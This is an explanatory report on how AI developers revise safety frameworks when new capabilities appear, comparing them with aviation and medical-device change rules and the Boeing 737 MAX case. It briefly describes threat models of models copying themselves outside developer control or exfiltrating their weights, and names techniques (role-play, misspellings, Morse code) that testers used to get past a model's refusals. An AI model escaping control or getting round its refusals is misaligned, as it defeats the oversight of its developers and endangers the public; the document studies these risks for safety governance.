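# Patching or rebuilding an AI safety framework when new capabilities arrive

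## What a safety framework contains and what it means to patch or rebuild one

An AI safety framework is an AI developer's policy stating which abilities would make one of its models dangerous and which protections it will have in place before it builds or releases such a model. These policies deal with severe harm, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in 2023, drawing on ideas from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

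Three of these policies have the longest history. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three companies have since revised their policies, sometimes changing a single test or definition and sometimes changing the kind of promise the company was making.

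### The parts of a framework

The core of a framework is a conditional promise, or if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay development or release if it needs more time to prepare them. A full framework supports that promise with six parts: a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, a required safeguard, a decision-maker and a reporting duty. The Endowment's example of a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon shows what each part does.

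The threat model is an account of how an AI model could lead to catastrophe. For example, few people know how to make a biological weapon, and hardly any of them want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the shortage of expertise by giving interactive help to anyone with access. The threat model also depends partly on facts outside AI. If controls on synthetic DNA were tight enough, expertise alone might not be enough to make a weapon.

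The capability threshold is the point at which an ability becomes dangerous enough to act on. In this example, the model reaches it when it could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The Endowment's notes suggest a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. They also suggest that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

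The ideal evaluation would have novices build and release a real weapon, so nobody can run it, and researchers use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, at far lower cost, ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. The questions are useful because they are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that does badly on them probably could not coach a weapon-maker either. Good answers are only weak evidence that a model could, since guiding a project takes more than answering questions.

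Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and extra training, which is called elicitation. Without it, a low score may only reflect poor testing. Because the tests are imprecise, companies leave a margin. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for the next danger level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly training compute adjusted for better methods. It aimed for tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real danger point, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

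The required safeguard in the weapons example covers both release and storage. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined person reliably fails to get such advice from it. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can.

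Somebody then has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the team that ran the weapons tests would write up the evidence. A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would review it and propose next steps. The chief executive or a designee would make the decision, and the board could reverse it. The advisory group could not block a decision, since the leadership could decide without it.

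The reporting duty specifies who must be kept informed. OpenAI's team was to report every month to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Those reports must list any deficiencies in carrying out the policy. Anthropic also promised to publish test results after releasing a model, where possible.

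Published frameworks vary in how much of this they contain. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to full elicitation in seven.

A new capability can break one part of a safety framework and leave the others intact. If a model answers every question in a biology test correctly, the company needs a harder test, but its threat model and safeguards may still be sound. If a model can do damage during training, a rule about release will not prevent it, however good the test attached to that rule.

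### How a safety case differs from a framework

A framework is a standing policy for all of a company's most capable models. It differs from a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once showed that a product was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because it did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

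A safety case has four components, and Buhl and colleagues sketch them for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use:

- The objective is a level of risk. In the sketch, the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
- The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. This is an inability argument, and it breaks down into claims that the model has not crossed certain capability limits.
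- The evidence includes test results, reports from outside experts who attacked the system, and forecasts of how much better tools and prompts could make it.
- The scope states where and for how long the argument holds. Here it allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of further training. After that the developer must write a new case.

The framework supplies the safety case with thresholds to test against and safeguards to install. A developer can then use the case to record that it followed the framework for this model. Buhl and colleagues think that such a record is not enough, and that the developer must also explain why compliance makes the model safe, for example why a model just below a threshold poses an acceptable risk. Writing out this argument exposes hidden assumptions, and a company that cannot defend a threshold for its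 current model has a reason to amend the framework.

Safety cases also let a company write less specific rules. Its framework can require "sufficient" safeguards, and the company must then show in each model's safety case which safeguards those are. This is sensible where nobody can specify the right measures years ahead, but it depends heavily on whoever reviews the argument. Critics of safety cases in other industries say they can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still presented them as an "aspirational north star", harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

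A new capability can therefore invalidate a safety case while the framework still works. Once a model passes the weapons threshold, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability and has to argue that its safeguards are adequate. If the framework already has a rule for models past the threshold, it is working as intended. It falls short when it has no such rule, or when the rule requires something nobody knows how to do.

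### Why the authors expected to revise

The first frameworks had gaps of this kind, and the companies were open about them. Anthropic compared developing its policy to "building the airplane while flying it". The policy used "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which deal with existing pathogens, ASL-4 concerned systems that nobody had built. Anthropic offered only guesses about that level and promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model.

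In the post launching the policy, Anthropic (2023) called its commitments a "current best guess" and said ASL-4 might require assurance methods that were still unsolved research problems. The company had therefore promised to write rules it might be unable to meet.

OpenAI did fill in its upper levels. It graded four kinds of risk (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) from low to critical. It would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. But it described its thresholds from medium upwards as "speculative", expected its list of risks to prove incomplete, and called the text a "living document". In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called Google DeepMind's policy "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve significantly".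 The Carnegie Endowment pointed out a basic gap in that first version, which listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but did not specify which safeguards went with which level.

The companies also wrote down how they would change their frameworks. At OpenAI, a proposed amendment had to include the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it, and went through the same chain of advisers and executives as a test result. Anthropic required its board to approve changes after consulting the Trust, and promised to publish them before acting on them. It expected most updates to be "incremental", such as a new level or a slightly different set of tests. A revision therefore doesn't prove that a framework has failed, though a large one needs more explanation if the company expected only small ones.

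### Patches and rebuilds

A patch changes a threshold, a test or a safeguard but keeps the framework's logic and scope. A rebuild changes what the framework covers, the basis for its safety argument, or the kind of promise it contains.

Suppose a company's safety framework requires it to add safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. Its staff find that models with that score still fail against any real network, so the company raises the threshold to 70 percent. This change is a patch because the framework still addresses the same danger, covers the same models, and requires the same safeguards when a model reaches the threshold.

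Suppose the same company's rules apply only to models it releases. Its engineers realise that a model with internet access during training could attack a network before anyone has considered releasing it, so the company extends the rules to models still in training. This change is a rebuild, even if every pass mark stays the same, because staff now have to test at different times, guard against the model's own actions as well as those of customers, and give someone the authority to stop a training run.

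The length of an amendment is a poor guide to whether it is a patch or a rebuild. Anthropic's log of its policy versions shows both kinds of change. According to Anthropic (2026), the company added a new threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. This was a patch, though it may sound like a major step, because it added one threshold to an existing set. Two months later, Anthropic made a smaller patch that lowered its ASL-3 security standard, amending one footnote so that the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called Version 3.0, of February 2026, a "comprehensive rewrite".

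The terms "patch" and "rebuild" describe the kind of change, not its quality, since a patch may be enough to fix a problem and a rebuild may weaken a framework. Older safety-critical industries have formal tests for when a change to a system requires a new safety argument, and these tests give a firmer basis for judgement than the labels alone.

### Other reasons for a framework to change

New capabilities are only one cause of revision. In October 2024, after completing a round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It explained that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. In April 2026 it made a governance change, giving the Trust the power to request outside review of its Risk Reports, the company's recurring accounts of the dangers its models pose.

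Competition can also lead a company to change its framework. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) suggested a clause that would let a developer keep building stronger models if it believed its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe. Either clause would let a company loosen its rules even if its own models had not changed.

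The law now shapes safety frameworks too. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and describe how they set and assess their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. If a signatory's newest model reaches the top tier, the signatory therefore has to add another.

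Strong safeguards are expensive, however, which gives companies a motive to narrow a rule even when their models' capabilities haven't changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

A framework change that follows a new model is thus weak evidence that the model forced the change. The evidence is stronger if the amended clause deals with the model's new ability, and if the company had already reported that its old test or safeguard no longer worked. The company's stated reason also helps, but companies have an interest in giving a flattering one, and it is often too vague to settle the matter. When Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, the company explained in its log only that the new wording would "better track the threat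 model of concern". Either a stronger model or a second look at the old wording could have prompted that change.

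## How other industries and the law decide that a change needs a new safety argument

When makers of aircraft and medical devices alter an approved product, they also have to decide how much of the old safety argument still holds. Having to prove everything again after each change would lead them to put off useful improvements, but if they never had to, a long series of small changes could turn an approved product into one that nobody had properly examined. Regulators in both industries have written rules to avoid both outcomes.

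### The aviation rule on changed products

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Safety standards become stricter over time, but a manufacturer can usually keep building an approved design to the standards that applied when it sought approval. When it modifies the design, section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, the Changed Product Rule, determines which standards the modified aircraft must meet. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explained that the rule was needed because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with several changes to older ones.

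The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) sorts major design changes into three classes:

- A change is "not significant" if the basic design and the assumptions behind its approval survive. The manufacturer may keep to the older standards, unless they are inadequate for the new feature.
- A change is "significant" if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration, if it no longer follows the same principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. Any one of these is enough. The changed parts, and everything the change affects, must then meet the latest standards, although the manufacturer can apply for exceptions.
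- A change is "substantial" if it is so extensive that most of the existing evidence no longer applies. The manufacturer must then apply for a new type certificate.

The FAA's examples of changes that invalidate assumptions include pressurising a previously unpressurised fuselage, converting a land plane to operate from water, and letting an aircraft fly outside the limits of its approved design. The converted plane may look much the same as before, but earlier runway tests are little help in predicting how it will land on water.

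When a manufacturer substantially changes an aircraft, it can argue from similarity to the old design only if the models and methods that showed the old aircraft to be safe also work for the new one. Otherwise, it has to start the safety argument again.

The manufacturer also has to add up small changes. If it has already made weight increases of 4 and 3 percent without moving to newer standards, and now proposes another 5 percent, it must treat the proposal as an increase of about 12 percent. Otherwise, a manufacturer could make any large change in steps too small to require newer standards. An AI company could do the same if it compared each model only with the previous one, so it should compare each model with the last one that had a full safety argument.

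The affected area can include parts that the manufacturer didn't change. For example, adding a fuel tank changes how fuel moves between tanks, so the whole fuel system may need review. The manufacturer proposes how to classify a change, but the FAA makes the final decision.

The criterion about assumptions is the easiest to apply to AI. A safety framework might assume that only a human user can start an attack, or that a model cannot do harm before release. A new model can make such an assumption false even if it has the same name, interface and customers as the old one. The aviation rule is harder to copy in one respect, because a manufacturer whose old argument fails can turn to the latest official standards, whereas an AI company often has to write the new standard itself.

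### The software change on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The main account of how the design was approved is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing chose to put new engines on its existing 737. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for a new aircraft. The new engines were larger and had to sit further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

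The FAA did recognise that the aircraft as a whole had changed. In July 2012 it classed the MAX as a significant change from the previous 737, so Boeing had to meet the latest standards except where it obtained an exception. One exception let Boeing omit a modern system that helps pilots prioritise warnings, on the grounds that installing it would be impractical. Some experts believe this system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

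MCAS itself received much less attention. Boeing's list of differences from the earlier aircraft contained 201 significant changes and mentioned MCAS only briefly. According to the Insurance Journal (2020), two lines in the 482 slides for a technical briefing in May 2012 referred to MCAS, describing it as a minor modification to an existing system. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the older speed trim system. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software, but concluded that the company had played it down.

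Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. The original version worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after two senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

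Boeing's safety argument also depended on how quickly a crew would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel that the FAA convened after the crashes, describes the calculation. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. In that time the stabilizer, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would move a little over one degree, which the pilot could overcome. At that speed, however, the redesigned system could reach its full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", a finding that Boeing never gave the FAA.

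The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, and that the rule had worked for discrete changes but had not dealt adequately with cumulative effects or interactions between systems. Reviewers had to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was the same as on the older 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so it fell outside the review. But MCAS acted on the readings of a single such sensor, and false readings triggered it in both crashes. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine the areas that affect a change. It also criticised the FAA's guidance on substantial changes for concentrating on large structural alterations and ignoring changes in software or in the crew's role.

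The FAA had also depended on Boeing to point out what mattered. Because Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, the "FAA did not focus on the system during certification reviews," according to a later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, quoted in The Columbian.

The inspector general still lists its recommendation to update the rule as open. In July 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommended, among other things, that the FAA clearly define "assumptions used for certification", the rule's most important phrase.

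AI companies are in a weaker position than Boeing was, because they classify their own changes and usually no regulator makes the final decision. As with Boeing's sensor, a company may also leave a monitor or filter unchanged and assume it still works, even though a new model exposes it to conditions nobody tested it for.

### Medical software and approval in advance

Manufacturers bring most medical devices to market in the United States by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They must submit again before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or any major change to its intended use.

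The FDA's 2017 guidance on software turns this into a series of questions. If an update only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, the manufacturer can simply record it. It needs a new submission in any of these situations:

- The change creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the existing controls do not deal with effectively.
- The change requires a new or modified control against such harm.
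- The change could significantly affect how the device performs its clinical function.

Applied to AI, the second condition means that if a model needs a new safeguard against severe harm, the safety argument for the previous model no longer covers it. Adding the safeguard may be only a patch to the company's framework, but the model still needs a new safety case.

The manufacturer compares each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, so a series of minor updates can add up to a change that needs review, as in aviation.

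Repeated submissions could delay every improvement to software that learns from data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a manufacturer get a range of future changes approved in advance. The FDA expects a plan to describe the intended modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. For instance, the manufacturer of a program that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals. Its plan would specify the new data, the tests and the pass marks. The manufacturer could then release a retrained version without a new submission, but only if that version passed the tests. The plan would not allow the manufacturer to turn the program into a tool for a different medical purpose.

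An AI company's if-then commitment resembles such a plan because the company decides in advance how it will handle a more capable model, but no regulator approves the commitment. A plan also works only for changes that its writers can describe. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 later was in effect a promise to write another plan.

### Keeping a safety case up to date

The US rules set out when a manufacturer needs fresh approval, while a safety case helps engineers find which parts of the safety argument need fresh work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a document that engineers begin at the start of development and maintain until they retire the system. It draws on continuing risk management, in which engineers identify hazards, reduce them, monitor the remaining risk and record who has accepted it. They track the hazards in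 a hazard log, which can also list who will deal with each one.

The people who write a safety argument maintain it by recording the assumptions behind each claim and choosing something to monitor that would reveal if an assumption had failed. Engineers call the argument a "dynamic safety case" when this monitoring feeds directly into it. When an assumption fails, the writers reopen every claim that depends on it and can leave the rest unchanged.

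Suppose a company argues that its model could not coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Its evidence is a low score on laboratory questions, and it assumes that better prompts and tools will not raise the score past a set limit within a year. Staff check this assumption by repeating the test every three months with the best tools available. If the score passes the limit, they must reopen the claim that the model lacks the ability. They must also reopen any claim that light safeguards are enough, because it relied on the first claim. Their argument that nobody has stolen the model's weights can remain, because it does not depend on the score.

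An expiry date, like the one-year limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, helps only if progress roughly matches the forecast. If a new tool produces a year's worth of improvement in a month, the company needs to notice at that point instead of waiting for the year to end.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that most published work concentrates on the decision to release a model. The developer finishes training, tests the model and argues that it is safe because the tests did not reveal a dangerous ability. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout development, and testing what happens when a bird strikes it is only one step among many.

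Under the rules used in other industries, a developer would ask earlier what it could change. For weapons knowledge, it could look first at the training data, then at refusal training, and then at protections around the released product. At each step it would record what risk was left and why the next measure was necessary. These records would also make later revision easier, because if a new way of phrasing requests defeated the refusal training, staff could look up which risk that training had covered.

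Feakins and colleagues similarly doubt proposals to split the argument into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They also reject a suggestion that companies turn successful arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case has to change with its system. They warn that without continuous risk management, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision the company has already made.

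This criticism has force because AI researchers originally justified safety cases by citing the method's record in other industries. AI companies can't rely on that record if they leave out the practices that produced it. The criticism is less conclusive about what would work instead. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from older industries may not transfer to large AI models, and their alternative is an illustrative outline that no company has used. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines answer part of the objection by extending safety cases to training runs.

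### What the law requires when a framework changes

Until recently, only an AI company's own promises limited when and how it could revise its safety framework. Laws and official codes now impose some duties too.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to describe in them the criteria that trigger an update. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require a regulator to approve the change first, so a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes both on time.

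The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a more detailed list of triggers. Signatories agree to assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds include material changes in how the company develops models, serious incidents or near misses, safeguards that have become less effective, and models with materially different capabilities. Because the duty also covers likely changes, a company should not wait for a new ability to cause harm before reassessing its framework. Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they changed the framework.

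OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet these duties. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under Chapter 7 of the new document, the company's Safety Advisory Group, several senior officers and its executive leadership may propose updates to the document, and its legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", though the chapter gives neither body an express veto. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

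The chapter also provides for an assessment at least every 12 months. The legal department may consider changes in the law, model capabilities, safeguards and industry practice, as well as incidents at other companies. A new capability is therefore a recognised reason for revision, but the chapter does not specify how large a change in capability must be before OpenAI has to act.

Other parts of the document come closer to the way engineers maintain a safety case. For each covered model, OpenAI must write down why it considers the risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models subject to EU law, OpenAI must reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The document's examples are a change in capability through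 further training, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether reports on its most capable models need updating. It allows itself to skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The new model will have its own report, but if the old model stays in use, its report may remain out of date.

These duties make revisions easier to see and challenge, but they do less to settle whether a revision is big enough. Neither the California law nor OpenAI's chapter has an equivalent of the FAA's distinction between a significant and a substantial change, so a company follows the same procedure whether it changes one threshold or abandons the idea behind all of them.

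### How long a safety margin lasts

A sound revision can still come too late. A company has time to prepare safeguards or rewrite its rules if its tests raise an alarm before capabilities reach a dangerous level. How much time it has depends on the size of that margin and how fast capabilities advance.

Let the margin be a factor *B*, so that a model must become *B* times more capable, on whatever scale the company uses, to go from the alarm to the danger point. Let capability on that scale grow by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *gᵗ*. The margin runs out when *gᵗ* = *B*, which gives:

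*t* = log *B* / log *g*

Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the margin would last log 6 / log 10 = 0.78 years, or a little over nine months.

The company gets only part of that time, because a model may cross the alarm point just after one round of tests and go unnoticed until the next. The table shows how much time would remain in that worst case, assuming a sixfold margin and steady growth.

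| Growth per year | Margin lasts | Time left with tests every 3 months | Time left with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 15.5 months | 12.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 10 times | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 36 times | 6 months | 3 months | None |

The company has to interpret the results, design a response, approve it and put it into effect in whatever time is left. Any revision that takes longer is late, even if its content is right. The annual reviews that the law now requires are too slow by themselves if capability grows by more than the margin each year, which for a sixfold margin means growing more than sixfold.

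If progress doubles in speed, the margin lasts half as long. A company whose models are speeding up its own research therefore needs either a wider margin or a faster way to change its rules.

Growth is also uneven, because a new training run can raise capability in a single jump. Anthropic's rule of testing after every fourfold increase limited this problem, but a model just below the alarm point at one test could be at two-thirds of the danger point by the next. Only 1.5-fold growth would then remain before the danger point, which would take about two months at a tenfold annual rate.

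The formula also requires the company to know how big its margin is. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests could not establish the sixfold buffer. Tests measure what a model can do now, but the size of the buffer also depends on how much more compute would make the model dangerous. If the real margin had been twofold, it would have lasted less than four months at tenfold annual growth. Anthropic could not have reliably distinguished a twofold margin from a sixfold one, so it could not know how quickly it needed to revise its policy. Effective compute is also an imperfect scale, because some dangerous abilities may improve faster than compute does.

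### Five questions about a new capability

When a new capability puts a safety framework under strain, the right repair depends on which part has failed. Five questions help to find it:

1. **Did it break a test?** The test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. The company needs a harder test or a better way of drawing out the model's ability.
2. **Did it break a threshold?** The test may work, but the threshold is in the wrong place or is too vague for anyone to tell whether a model has reached it. The company has to move it, divide it or define it more clearly.
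3. **Did it break a safeguard?** The framework correctly identifies the model as dangerous, but the required protection no longer stops the harm. The company needs a stronger protection, or has to withhold the model until it has one.
4. **Did it break the scope of the rules?** The harm can happen at a time or place that the rules do not cover, so the company has to extend them.
5. **Did it break the premise of the argument?** Something that the whole argument took for granted is no longer true, as when a model becomes too capable for an inability argument. The company has to find another reason to think the model safe.

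A patch can repair a test, a threshold or a safeguard, but if the framework's scope or premise fails, the framework must be rebuilt. One capability can cause several of these failures at once, and a company under pressure has a reason to name only the easiest to fix, much as Boeing's employees preferred to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system.

The history of revisions can show that a company misdiagnosed the problem. If it replaces a test and the new test fails on the next model within months, the mistake may be assuming that this kind of test can show that a model is safe. The company needs to consider the combined effect of all such patches since anyone last examined the whole argument, as with the FAA's weight increases.

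## Reasoning models and OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI replaced the beta of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, almost sixteen months after publishing it. In between, it began releasing models that work through a problem at length before answering, and then an agent that could research a question on the internet by itself. Both made the beta's way of scoring models less reliable.

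### How the beta scored a model

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded risks from low to critical in cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In persuasion, a model rated medium could write as convincingly as a typical newspaper opinion piece, while one rated critical could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In autonomy, a model rated medium could complete a chain of actions such as renting a server. One rated critical could survive and copy itself outside OpenAI's control, get its own weights past the company's security, or do AI research with no human help.

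OpenAI promised to score each model twice. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would take a version with no safety measures and fine-tune it for the misuse in question to approximate the worst case. This score determined how strong the company's security had to be. For the post-mitigation score, testers would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. This score determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further, so the company could release a model with high-risk abilities if its safeguards brought the score down to medium.

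OpenAI also promised tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Independent auditors would check the scores, and staff would run emergency safety drills. The beta had only one sentence on the risk that a model might start harmful tasks on its own. It called for "dependable evidence" that a model with critical abilities would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

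### What reasoning models and research agents changed

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. It used reinforcement learning to train both models to produce a long chain of thought, in which they try different strategies and correct mistakes. In February 2025 it released deep research, an agent that ran on an early version of o3, a stronger model, and could search the web, read files and run code over many steps.

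OpenAI publishes a "system card" with the safety results for each major model. The ratings below come from OpenAI (2024) for o1, OpenAI's card for the smaller o3-mini, and its *Deep Research System Card* (2025).

| Category | o1 (December 2024) | o3-mini (January 2025) | Deep research (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium |
| CBRN weapons | Medium | Medium | Medium |
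| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium |

None of the three models scored above medium, so the beta framework allowed OpenAI to release them all. But the results behind the ratings depended heavily on how testers ran the models.

Test results depended partly on how many attempts a model got. OpenAI tested hacking with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. With web access, deep research solved 29.6 percent of the professional-level challenges on a single attempt, but 70 percent when it had twelve attempts at each. An attacker may need only one success and can pay for more than twelve attempts.

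A reasoning model can do better by using more computing power on each answer, so its ability is no longer fixed when training ends. A test score applies only to the amount of computing power used in that test. OpenAI therefore described its results as a lower bound and warned that longer runs, further training or different supporting software could reveal abilities its tests had missed.

METR's tests of an early version of o1 showed how much the model's performance depended on its supporting software, or scaffolding. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed weaker than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the scaffolding, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR thought about 70 percent of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 used its tools incorrectly.

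Web access could also inflate a score, because deep research sometimes found published solutions to the hacking challenges. When OpenAI excluded those attempts, the single-attempt score on professional challenges fell from 29.6 to 17.7 percent, and browsing no longer gave a clear advantage.

The post-mitigation score had a separate flaw, because the test did not involve anyone trying to get around the model's refusals. OpenAI asked deep research detailed questions about each stage of making a biological weapon. The version without safety training scored above 20 percent at every stage, while the finished version refused to help and scored zero on the physical steps. But outside testers had defeated some of deep research's refusals in other areas with role-playing, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. OpenAI didn't use such refusals to lower its ratings, and kept both o1 and deep research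 at medium with their safeguards in place.

This flaw would matter more once a model reached the high threshold, because release would then depend on how well the safeguards worked. In the deep research card, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and said it expected them to cross that threshold soon. It published version 2 of the framework seven weeks later.

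### What version 2 changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives four reasons for the update. The most important is that OpenAI had so far relied on its models' limitations to keep them safe, and would soon have to rely on safeguards. Another is that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models with less training, so it released them more often and had to test them faster. The other two are the growing number of companies building advanced models and a year's experience with safety frameworks.

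| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Score of medium or below with safeguards | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
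| When OpenAI tests | Before, during and after training, including after each doubling of effective compute | Before covered deployments, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores | Outside testing when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |

OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
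- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the ability that would cause the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause that harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after the initial event.

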